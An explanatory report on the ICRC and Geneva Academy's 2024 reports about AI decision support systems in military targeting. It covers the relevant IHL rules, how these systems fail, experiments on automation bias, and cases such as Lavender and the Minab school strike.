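# The ICRC and Geneva Academy's work on AI decision support systems in military targeting

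## The 2024 reports and the law they apply

A decision support system (DSS) is a computer tool that informs a human decision by presenting or analysing information or by proposing options. An AI DSS does this with artificial intelligence, which today is mainly machine learning. In machine learning, software derives rules from data instead of following steps written by a programmer. In military targeting, an AI DSS may mark a building on a map, add a name to a list or forecast where an enemy unit will go next, and a person then decides whether to attack.

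Two Geneva institutions examined AI decision support systems (AI DSS) in a 2024 report. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organization mandated by international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how armed conflict is fought and protects those not, or no longer, fighting. The Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights teaches and researches that law. For about a decade, lawyers and diplomats discussing military AI had concentrated on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The two institutions turned to decision support because, as the ICRC explains in its summary of the report, *Artificial intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making*, people had come to see that AI has much broader military uses. Zhou (2024) raises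 a sharper concern in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making*, that the way an AI DSS works makes it harder for the human to exercise judgement at all.

The ICRC first called for a "human-centred" approach to military AI in a June 2019 paper, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, which it updated in 2021. The paper sorts military uses of AI into robotic systems (including weapons), cyber and information warfare, and decision-making. It describes decision-making as perhaps the most far-reaching of these. This category includes decisions about whom to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and even decisions about nuclear weapons.

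The US Department of Defense used the phrase "human-centred" in its 2018 AI strategy, and in 2019 the ICRC gave it a legal basis. IHL rules apply to human beings, who must comply with them and answer for violations, and a commander cannot transfer that responsibility to software. The design of a system therefore has to start from its user's legal obligations. On this view, AI tools should augment decision-makers without replacing them, and may have to work at "human speed" so that a person can still intervene. The ICRC conceded that such a general principle would not be enough and that particular applications, of which targeting with an AI DSS is one, might need their own rules.

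### The joint project and its two reports

The ICRC and the Geneva Academy's Swiss Chair of IHL began a joint initiative on the "Digitalization of Conflict" in autumn 2020. Robin Geiß, who then held the chair, argued in the Academy's *New Research Initiative Addresses the Digitalization of Armed Conflict* (2020) that IHL applies to every new technology of war, but that the speed of change calls for constantly reassessing whether its rules still protect people well enough. The ICRC's *Digitalization of conflict joint initiative* asks what risks people face on a digital battlefield, whether international law deals with those risks adequately, and, if it does not, what law or policy could.

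The project first examined cyber operations. Around 30 cyber experts discussed the harm to people from these operations at an online workshop in early 2021, and Geiß announced in the Geneva Academy's *Experts Discuss the Humanitarian and Societal Impact of Military Cyber Operations* (2021) that later workshops would cover AI-supported decisions. The Geneva Academy's *The Digitalization of Armed Conflict* lists three papers from this phase in 2021, on the protection of societies, of data and of the global information space, followed in 2022 by a primer on the "future digital battlefield" and a study of the societal risks of cyber operations. The project ran until December 2024, with a last publication in November 2025, according to the Geneva Academy's *Digitalization of armed conflicts*.

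Two online workshops on AI followed in November 2022. They dealt with AI DSS in decisions on the use of force, including the selection of targets. An annex to the consultation report lists 36 invited experts from armed forces, government ministries, companies and universities.

Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Academy, wrote the consultation report, with contributions from Neil Davison and Georgia Hinds of the ICRC. Its findings are not necessarily the views of the ICRC, the Academy or the experts who took part, so nothing in it is a statement of ICRC policy, even where the two agree. The Geneva Academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024) gives the aim as a "preliminary understanding" of the risks and of the measures that might reduce them. The evidence comes from expert discussion, with no experiments or inspections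 of systems in the field.

The report's imprint gives February 2024, its suggested citation gives March, and the Academy announced publication on 13 May. The conversations behind the report were eighteen months old by then, which is a long time for this technology.

A second study, the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, came out alongside it. Commissioned by the ICRC, Arthur Holland Michel, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, used interviews and research to examine what military DSS do and where their limits lie. The study's summary qualifies the definition of a DSS by stating that such systems do not "make" decisions but often influence them significantly. The ICRC hosted a joint launch of both works at its headquarters on 14 May 2024, with Holland Michel, Greipl and Hinds on the panel, according to the programme in the Geneva Academy's *Artificial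 Intelligence in Military Decision Making* (2024).

### The law of a single strike

Both works assess an AI DSS mainly against the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty usually known as Additional Protocol I. The ICRC also considers the treaty's central rules on attacks to be customary law, which binds even states that never joined it.

Suppose an army believes enemy fighters are storing rockets in a village school. Families live in the houses across the road. The planning staff propose an air strike for the next morning.

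The first rule is distinction, which allows an army to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. A school is a civilian object. Under Article 52, it becomes a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If fighters stored rockets in a school but removed them for good overnight, the school is therefore a civilian object again by morning, even if last week's photographs clearly show the rockets there.

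The staff will often be unsure whether an object is contributing to military action. If it normally serves civilian purposes, they must presume that it is not. The treaty names schools, houses and places of worship as examples. Article 50 has a similar rule for people. A man carrying crates into the school at dusk may be a fighter or the caretaker, and if doubt remains about whether he is a civilian, the staff must consider him one. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the hostilities. A fighter gains protection if he surrenders or if wounds leave him unable to defend himself.

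The Protocol gives no percentage at which doubt begins. The ICRC writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the definitions of "combatant" and "military objective" call for assessments of context and value that no formula can wholly capture. If an AI DSS reports that a building is 85 per cent likely to be a weapons store, someone still has to decide whether to trust that figure and whether the remaining 15 per cent amounts to doubt in the legal sense.

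If the rockets are there, the staff must next consider proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated concrete and direct military advantage. They have to weigh the harm to the families across the road and the damage to their houses against the value of destroying these particular rockets. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and the treaty does not say how to convert one into the other. Both are also forecasts, since the rule concerns the harm one could expect and the advantage one anticipated before the strike. The judgement therefore depends directly on the quality of the information the staff have. If a system undercounts the people in those houses, the staff will start with too low an estimate of civilian harm.

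The duty to take precautions requires an army to do everything feasible to verify targets and to avoid, or at least minimize, civilian harm. In the example, Article 57 obliges the staff to check that the school is a military objective. They must choose a weapon and a method that spare the neighbours as far as feasible, such as a smaller bomb or an hour when the road is empty. They must give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If a depot outside the village offers a similar military advantage with less danger to civilians, they must choose the depot. If children arrive at the school and the expected harm becomes excessive, the army must cancel or suspend the attack.

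Article 57 places several of these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC bases its insistence on human judgement on that wording. Human judgement here means a person's own assessment of whether an attack is lawful, which a system may inform but not replace. The article still allows the use of software, which may help staff verify a target by searching more sources in less time. In its paper on AI, the ICRC wrote that such systems may enable better decisions and lower the risk to civilians, but it warned in the same passage that over-reliance on the same algorithmic analyses might produce worse decisions and violations of the law. The outcome depends on how good the output is and on what the person does with it.

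### Decision support and autonomous weapons

AI DSS and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) are separate categories, defined by different features. A weapon is an AWS if, after a person activates it, information from its sensors triggers the application of force whenever something matches a generalized "target profile", such as the shape or infrared signature of a type of vehicle. It need not contain any AI. The ICRC counts mines as crude examples, together with certain close-in defence guns and some loitering munitions, which wait in the air for a target. A missile that locks on to a target its user has already chosen is not an AWS in this sense.

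Greipl, Davison and Hinds distinguish AI decision support systems (AI DSS) from autonomous weapon systems (AWS) by the stage of the decision and by who selects the target. An AI DSS is used while people are still gathering information, comparing options and deciding, whereas the distinctive role of an AWS comes at the end, when force is applied. With an AI DSS, a human still selects the target, at least formally. A human activates an AWS, but the match between sensor data and a target profile determines what it hits.

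In the planned strike, if an AI DSS marks the school, the commander knows which building is in question, can ask for another photograph, and can reject the target. If the commander instead sends a loitering munition to circle over the district and strike anything that matches the profile of a rocket launcher, the commander has still made a decision, but without knowing which vehicle will trigger the strike, exactly where or when it will happen, or who will be beside the vehicle.

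This is why the ICRC wants new law for AWS. On 12 May 2021 it recommended that states adopt binding rules prohibiting AWS whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and AWS that apply force against persons. For all other AWS, it proposed requiring effective human supervision and limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for instance to places without civilians. The ICRC and the United Nations renewed the call for a treaty in August 2026, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

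These proposals rest on the ICRC's legal view that an attack by an AWS begins at activation, because that is the last moment when a human can make the assessments IHL requires. The user must therefore be satisfied in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. Nobody can do that for a weapon that moves over a wide area among civilians. Tight limits on targets, area and duration reduce the possible strikes to a number that a person can judge beforehand.

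An AI DSS does not raise that problem in the same form. The Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence, and a DSS commits none, so the rules on attacks apply to the strike that follows and to the people who plan and order it. Those people can still judge the strike on its own facts, and the concern is whether they make real use of that opportunity. Because of this difference, the ICRC leaves DSS outside the scope of its paper on AWS and refers readers to its separate 2025 submission on military AI to the UN Secretary-General.

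Decision support systems and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) are less distinct in engineering than in law. The ICRC pointed out in its earlier paper that software that recognizes vehicles in images can steer a weapon or put a box around a lorry on an analyst's screen. It also said that once a system initiates an attack directly, instead of producing advice for a human, it is in effect an AWS. The classification therefore depends on the person between the output and the weapon. If a commander approves whatever appears on the screen, the system is still formally decision support, but the commander supplies little of the judgement that justifies classifying it that way.

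## What the systems produce and where they fail

The commander in the village case sees only the last product of a long chain of data processing. The chain starts with drone video, satellite photographs, intercepted calls, mobile phone locations and perhaps an informant's report. Software adds times and coordinates to this material and merges records that seem to concern the same person or building. A trained model then uses the records to produce, for example, a label for an object, a score for a person or a head count for a house. Other software compares the result with a threshold the armed force has set and puts whatever passes on a map or a list. An officer who opens the entry for the school may read "probable weapons store" without looking at the photograph the label is based on, which shows men with crates.

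Some of this software describes what is there now, such as a lorry in the schoolyard. Some predicts what will happen, such as how many people will be in the street at six in the morning. Prescriptive software recommends an action. According to the ICRC's summary of his study, Holland Michel, who also wrote the background paper annexed to the consultation report, expects all such systems to influence military decisions significantly more as machine learning and data collection advance.

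How easily an officer can catch a system's error depends on the kind of task. An officer can check a description against another photograph, but nobody can check a forecast of civilian deaths until after the strike. A recommendation cannot be checked against any single fact.

### From video and phone records to a plan

Project Maven, a US military programme, was first meant to help label data for the campaign against Islamic State, according to *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024). Its software detects objects in drone video by marking a region of a frame, classifies them by assigning the region to a class such as "lorry", and tracks them by linking the marks from frame to frame. At the tactical level, where units fight particular engagements, a drone crew can use this to see that a lorry has stopped at a school. At the operational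 level, where a headquarters plans a campaign, weeks of such detections may reveal a supply route.

Searching phone metadata for couriers is mostly operational work. Metadata show who called whom, when and from where, but not what was said. Analysts supply the records of a few known couriers, and the software finds combinations of habits that set them apart from everyone else. It then ranks the rest of the population by how closely their habits match. The result is a statistical inference, though it looks like a description ("this man is a courier"), and nobody may have seen the person carry a message.

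Collateral damage estimation and weapon matching happen closer to the strike. Vestner (2024) explains in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that the US method for estimating collateral damage has five levels and estimates how many civilians an attack may injure or kill. One American program estimates how many non-combatants are in an area and predicts the make-up of its population from the types of vehicle there. Weapon-matching software simulates how different munitions would affect the target and its surroundings, so that planners can compare the munitions.

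Newer tools also predict indirect effects, such as the loss of water after a strike on a power line. They combine military intelligence with maps, open sources and humanitarian data. According to a March blog post from the ICRC (2026), there is little public documentation of their military uses, although civilian operators have long used similar models to predict cascading infrastructure failures.

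Zhou and Greipl (2024) mention systems that recommend military strategy at the strategic level, where governments and high commands set the aims of a war. Bode and Bhila find that most current uses are below that level. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) write in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that commanders at the operational level are the most interested in decision support systems, because they have to integrate a lot of information quickly.

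That is also where language models have entered military planning. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the expert workshops, and the consultation report deals chiefly with systems that classify, score and predict. A language model can instead write a whole plan. The experimental system COA-GPT generates several "courses of action", the alternative plans that a staff compares before a commander chooses. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, accepts that such systems can speed up planning and reduce staff workload, but warns against relying too heavily on their outputs and on quantitative metrics. Gallitelli bases this warning on military theory and on historical failures, including that of Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who relied on statistics in the Vietnam War.

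A written plan also mixes the three kinds of task. Its first sentence may describe where the enemy is, its second may predict a withdrawal, and its third may recommend a strike on the road. The second and third sentences still read well even if the first is wrong.

### How an output goes wrong

An image classifier can label a scene correctly and still leave out what staff need to know. Suppose it labels a man outside a school "person with rifle". He may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding a flock. The classifier was trained on labelled images, and its label contains none of the local knowledge needed to tell which he is. Engineers call this difference between what the data contain and what a scene means to a person the semantic gap. If staff take "rifle" to mean "fighter", they may attack a civilian even though the software made no mistake.

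The gap has narrowed since 2022, because models that process images and text together can now describe a scene and answer questions about it, which the classifiers of that time could not do. But much of the legal question depends on facts the image doesn't show, which may include whether the man belongs to an armed group and whether the crates hold rockets or schoolbooks.

Wartime data are scarce and soon out of date. Zhou and Greipl note that war is volatile, so it is hard to find data that represent future battles as well as past ones. They also doubt that armed forces are investing enough in the data sets these systems need. In the village, a program that estimates population from the number of vehicles might give a low count because few cars are parked there, and so miss displaced families who arrived on foot.

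The enemy also has good reason to corrupt the data. Fighters can park a wooden launcher in a field, hide a real one under a tarpaulin, or hand their phones to someone else. Changes to an object's surface that are too small to mislead a human observer can sometimes change the label an image classifier gives it. A decoy may only waste a bomb, but a phone handed to a fighter's cousin may lead the army to the cousin's house.

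Bias is a more systematic kind of error, which affects some groups of people more than others. Bode and Bhila trace it through a system's life and distinguish three forms, including pre-existing and technical bias. Pre-existing bias enters the data from society. For instance, a list of traits that supposedly mark terrorist suspects may cause devout Muslims to be classified as extremists. Technical bias comes from a system's design. Models usually recognize rare objects less well than common ones, so a system trained on images of thousands of lorries and a handful of ambulances will tend to miss ambulances. Developers can correct the imbalance by adding synthetic examples, but only if they have noticed it.

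Emergent bias arises in use, when people bring their own assumptions to a system's output or accept it without question (automation bias). This bias can reinforce itself. For example, if a system keeps marking men from one neighbourhood as suspects and nobody corrects it, those labels become data for the next round.

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) gives an example of how a bias can stay hidden until a system is used in a new region. If the fighters in the training data come mostly from ethnic group A and the civilians from group B, the software may treat the appearance or dress of group A as a sign of being a fighter. This could improve its results in the region where the data came from, but in a region where the civilians also belong to group A, the software would put them on the target list.

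Bode and Bhila argue that such bias can be unlawful even when it is unintentional, since IHL forbids adverse distinction on grounds such as race, sex or religion. Their technical evidence is good and includes the well-documented higher error rates of image recognition for darker-skinned people. For military systems they rely mostly on hypothetical cases, because armed forces do not disclose their data sets. How the bias arises is therefore well established, but its size in any fielded targeting system is unknown.

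All these errors would matter less if the officer could see them. But a neural network computes its output from a very large number of parameters, none of which corresponds to a reason a person could read. This is the problem of understandability, or how far a user can grasp why a system produced an output. If the school's score rests mainly on one phone that a fighter sold last week, the officer may have no way of finding out. Wolf doubts that an operator could retrace such a classification in the time military operations allow, and expects at best a "human plausibility test", in which someone looks at the proposal and some of the data and asks whether it seems right. Language models do not solve this problem, because the fluent justification they can produce on request is another output and may not match the process that led to the recommendation.

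Online learning, in which a system keeps modifying its own parameters after deployment, makes past experience a poorer guide to how the system will behave. A commander may have trusted the system for a month with good reason and now be using one that behaves differently. Bode and Bhila fear that these changes will lead a targeting system that starts with a modest number of suspects to link more and more people to them. If the system treats each approved target as confirmation, officers who approve wrong targets are also training it to propose similar ones.

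Most accounts of these failures, including the consultation report, cover one system at a time. Zhou and Greipl later added that a single error can cascade when many systems contribute to the same decision. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) likewise describes decision-making on the use of force as complex and multi-layered. For example, if five linked systems are each correct 95 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and the final output is right only when all five are, that output will be right about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵).

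In practice, errors are often not independent, which creates a different danger. In the village, a video system mistakes a bread van for a supply lorry. A second system raises the school's score because a supply lorry stopped there, and a third adds the driver to a list of suspects because he visits a suspected depot. The officer now has three outputs that agree because they all depend on the first system's mistake.

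### Whether a legal judgement can be computed

Better engineering could reduce every one of these errors, but the consultation report's central legal claim would still stand. Doubt, military advantage and excessive harm depend on context and values, whereas software needs a goal expressed as a quantity, such as the distance between a bomb and its aim point. Zhou and Greipl therefore consider AI well suited to choosing a weapon or positioning forces, but hold that the evaluations IHL requires "cannot be converted to mathematical formulas or numerical values". On this view, an estimate that four civilians will die is evidence that the commander must weigh with the rest of the information when deciding whether four deaths would be excessive relative to the military advantage of destroying these rockets.

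Researchers have already turned the law into a formula, so the claim that no one can do so is wrong if taken literally. Vestner, who heads the security and law programme at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a computational model of proportionality. It gives numerical weights to civilian deaths, injuries and damage on one side, and counts factors such as ground gained, disruption of the enemy and preservation of one's own forces on the other. It adds probabilities and compares the totals.

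Vestner, writing independently of the consultation report, argues that states will have to specify what they mean by the law's vague terms because AI systems need precise parameters. He thinks the standard of a "reasonable military commander" will probably give way to pre-defined levels of statistical certainty. An armed force might treat doubt about a person's status as resolved once it is 80 per cent certain that the person is not a civilian. It could set other thresholds for other situations, though none below 50 per cent. It might class a precaution as not feasible if the precaution has less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm and would be a major military disadvantage. Vestner thinks these definitions will spread to decisions made without AI, because it is simpler for an army to use one set of concepts throughout. Allies who share their thresholds could even make the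 law more precise.

If the 80 per cent figure is accurate, twenty of every hundred people who score exactly 80 are civilians. Many lawyers would say that a one-in-five chance of killing a civilian is what the treaty means by doubt. In Vestner's favour, a commander who reports having "no doubt" also makes errors, at a rate nobody has recorded. Courts, allies and critics can at least dispute a published threshold.

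The formula still depends on a value judgement. Someone has to choose how much a child's life weighs against a rocket launcher, probably in an office, long before the strike and without knowing the village. Vestner acknowledges that states must set the numbers, so his dispute with the ICRC's lawyers is narrower than it first appears. He predicts that once armies rely on these systems, officers will apply a number in place of their own assessment, which is close to what Zhou and Greipl want to prevent. Even if his prediction is right, a commander who applies the threshold has not necessarily met the duty in Article 57.

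Wolf separates two steps that both sides tend to conflate. Legal qualification decides which class of people or objects an army may attack, such as the members of a certain armed group. Classification then decides whether a particular person or object belongs to that class. Wolf finds few signs that states intend to use AI for legal qualification in targeting. They use it for classification, where the output bears on a question of fact, so the argument about values has less force.

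Software can seldom detect the fact that makes someone a lawful target, such as membership of an armed group, so it classifies people by proxy features that tend to go with it. A uniform is a good proxy, but where fighters don't wear uniforms, a system may combine many weak proxies. Media reports on the Israeli system Lavender, whose accuracy is disputed, mention frequent changes of phone and a shared WhatsApp group with a known militant. In Wolf's invented example, a person with all ten features has a 90 per cent probability of being a fighter, compared with perhaps 75 or 80 per cent for nine features and 70 per cent for eight. An army that requires all ten features will miss many fighters. Accepting a partial match would find more of them but also mark more civilians as fighters.

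These figures are easy to misread because "rate of false positives" can mean either the share of all civilians whom the system wrongly marks as fighters or the share of marked people who are civilians. Wolf defines the term in the first sense and later uses it in the second. The difference is large when fighters are rare, as in a search of a whole population's phone records. In a region of one million people, 10,000 of them fighters, a system that marks 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians would mark 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians, so more than half of the people on its list would be civilians. For only one marked person in a hundred to be a civilian, the system could wrongly mark no more than about one civilian in 11,000.

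Wolf concludes that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage, including the choice of features and threshold, and that an army should first find out how often its system is wrong. If two in ten proposed targets are civilians, halving the error would save many lives and could justify a delay, but if the figure is one in a hundred, the duty might not require the same delay. The duty also covers finding the right person or building afterwards. In 1999 NATO aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building. Wolf sees no inherent reason an AI DSS must make more mistakes than people, so in some cases verification with AI may protect civilians better.

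The consultation report warns that it may be unlawful to target someone because of a threat prediction based on other people's past behaviour, and Zhou and Greipl say the lawfulness of such predictions depends partly on the training data. This is because civilians lose protection only through their own conduct. If 80 per cent of men with a similar call history later joined an attack, that figure describes the conduct of those men, not of the person being targeted.

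An enemy uniform is evidence that its wearer belongs to the enemy's forces now, and the law recognizes that membership as a ground for attack. A soldier who fires at the uniform still relies on generalization, as every identification arguably does, because he infers the wearer's status from how other people dress. But the law has no category for a person who will probably become dangerous. Resemblance to known couriers is an intermediate case, because it may be evidence that a man carries messages for an armed group, but someone still has to decide whether carrying messages makes him a lawful target. Vestner adds that direct participation also requires a link to one side of the conflict, which depends heavily on perceived intent. He expects armies to deduce participation from observable behaviour, much as they did in "signature strikes" on unnamed people whose activities fitted a profile.

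A staff officer can now give a language model the text of Article 57 and the facts of the village and receive several paragraphs on whether the harm would be excessive, without anyone having set a threshold. This challenges both Vestner's forecast, which assumes that AI needs exact parameters, and Zhou and Greipl's objection, which assumes that it needs a goal in mathematical form. The model's answer may be well reasoned, so the case for human judgement cannot rest mainly on what machines are unable to do. The wording of Article 57 supports that case more firmly because it leaves the assessment to the people planning the attack, regardless of the quality of the model's answer.

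## How automation bias and speed weaken human judgement

Article 57 makes the people who plan an attack responsible for assessing it, but it cannot ensure that they have time to do so. Greipl, Davison and Hinds trace the danger to how armed forces think about speed. Many officers learn to see combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient (make sense of what was observed), decide and act. A side that completes the loop faster can move again before the enemy has understood its last move.

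An armed force that wants to act faster needs more information, so it adds sensors, which soon collect more video and intercepted calls than its analysts can review. It then brings in an AI DSS to sort the material. The system proposes targets faster than the staff could find them, and each proposal needs a decision. If the number of officers stays the same, they have less time for each decision, until they approve outputs that nobody has checked, which can happen without anyone deciding to give up human judgement.

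In practice the number of officers may even fall. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American corps using twenty people and the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. If each group worked through 1,000 targets in 24 hours without rest, two thousand people could spend 48 hours of labour on each target, while twenty could spend about 29 minutes.

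Greipl, Davison and Hinds give three causes of over-reliance: automation bias, weak technical understanding and stress. Automation bias can make an officer act on a wrong output, or overlook a danger because the system gave no alert. An officer with little technical knowledge may not realize that a system trained in one region can fail in another. A stressed officer has less attention for contradictory evidence, such as a photograph that does not fit the label.

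They conclude that a DSS works much like an AWS when a person merely approves its outputs. If an officer approves every target on a list, removing the officer would change only the timing of the strikes. A DSS still differs from an AWS in that someone could examine the target it names. How closely the two resemble each other therefore depends on how people use the DSS, and can vary from one shift to the next. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, thinks people have underestimated AI DSS because they assume human oversight will catch errors.

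### A battle plan in twenty minutes

Holland Michel's background paper cites an American experiment in which a planning tool cut 16 hours of work to 20 minutes. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016) report the same figures for a test of their program, CADET, in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*. CADET dates from the late 1990s and uses hand-written rules, not machine learning. It turns an officer's sketch of an attack into a detailed schedule that can contain hundreds of tasks.

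The testers took five brigade attack exercises for which human staffs had already written schedules. They ran CADET on the same sketches, and a retired officer edited the results. Nine serving officers then graded the schedules from 0 to 10 without knowing whether a computer had helped make any of them. The human schedules averaged 4.4 and CADET's 4.2, a negligible difference.

The comparison of 16 hours with 20 minutes mixes two measures. The 16 hours are the combined labour of a staff, based on experienced observers' estimate that four or five officers usually needed three or four hours for such a schedule. Nobody timed these particular staffs. The 20 minutes are the time one person spent editing, after less than two minutes of computing. CADET therefore saved about 97 per cent of the labour, but it was only about ten times faster in elapsed time, which matters more in a race against an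 enemy.

The test did not measure how well anyone exercised judgement. The judges graded schedules on paper, so the grades do not show which plan would have worked in battle, and the judges did not score civilian harm or legality separately. The editor changed no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the entries, which could mean that CADET was almost entirely right or that the editor trusted it too much. The testers would have had to plant errors and count how many the editor found to tell the difference.

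Ground and colleagues also noticed that users struggled to understand the computer's schedules, even in a familiar format. They suggested that such a table may work well as shorthand for a planner's own reasoning but explain someone else's poorly. This matters for targeting because an officer who did not make the plan may not know which assumption to question.

Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002) were more confident after a related experiment. In *AI on the Battlefield*, they reported a potential for "dramatic time savings" and thought they had dispelled concerns about harm to the creative side of planning. Instructors at the US Army's staff college have since tried language models for the same purpose, and Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) presents their experiment as an example for the wider army to follow.

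### Experiments on over-reliance and under-reliance

The consultation report offers little evidence for its claim of over-reliance, since experts can identify a risk by discussing it but can't measure it that way. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tried to measure over-reliance in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was fully tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

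Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their knowledge. If they are right, an officer who has taken one short course on AI may rely on it more than one who has taken none.

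These figures measure reliance, which is not always excessive. A changed answer counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong. In practice, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, little better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The drop to 16 per cent is also uncertain because only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

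In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent, but both percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, according to a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

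The study also found under-reliance, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept incorrect advice.

Their counts give some reason to doubt this. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520, came with AI advice. The published total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely confirmed the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer in such a round would then count as having rejected correct advice, so the experiment probably exaggerates under-reliance.

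The cadets responded to evidence about the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in testing. The civilians made almost no distinction. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task and took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets also faced no danger, and the experiment could not show whether they would miss a threat when the system gave no warning.

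Evidence from other fields suggests that experience is not enough to prevent automation bias. Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, point to experienced radiologists whose diagnoses became less accurate when an AI gave them false results. Greater accuracy can make the problem worse, since an officer who rarely finds an error has little reason to expect one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

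Air defence crews have made mistakes both by trusting automated systems and by overriding them. In 2003 the US Patriot system misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles and fired on them twice. Stewart and Hinds quote an investigation's finding that "operators were trained to trust the system's software". In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. They examine Army and Navy air defence incidents alongside accidents with cars and airliners, and warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

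### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published the best-known account of over-reliance on AI in war, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. By their account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They said the army knew that about one identification in ten was wrong. If those figures applied to the whole list, officers would have spent about 206 hours checking it, and about 3,700 people on it would not have been militants.

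The Israeli military denied this. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting in the Washington Post, think the claim that officers had only seconds was probably wrong. They believe Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. That would shift the fault from the officer at the screen to the people who set the rules. An officer who obeys an order to accept a certain score is not showing automation bias, so training against it would not help, but a wrongly marked civilian is in the same danger.

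Some of the testimony supports this explanation. One of the magazine's sources, whom Dorsey quotes, said officers needed no special permission to bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, even if 20 civilians would die. An army can adopt such a rule without AI, but the rule has a greater effect when a system finds more targets.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Intercept (2026) reported at least 175 dead, most of them children. Later reports put the number of children killed at about 120.

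Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran, according to Newsweek. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The system contained Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, The Decoder reports. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this rate does not show how much attention each target received, since many people work at the same time and may have prepared some targets long before the war.

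The cause of the mistake is clearer than AI's role in it. The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the strike appeared to be American.

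Two later reports suggest that the army had the information it needed to avoid the strike. According to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unread because the relevant systems did not exchange data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The target-development software displayed such warnings.

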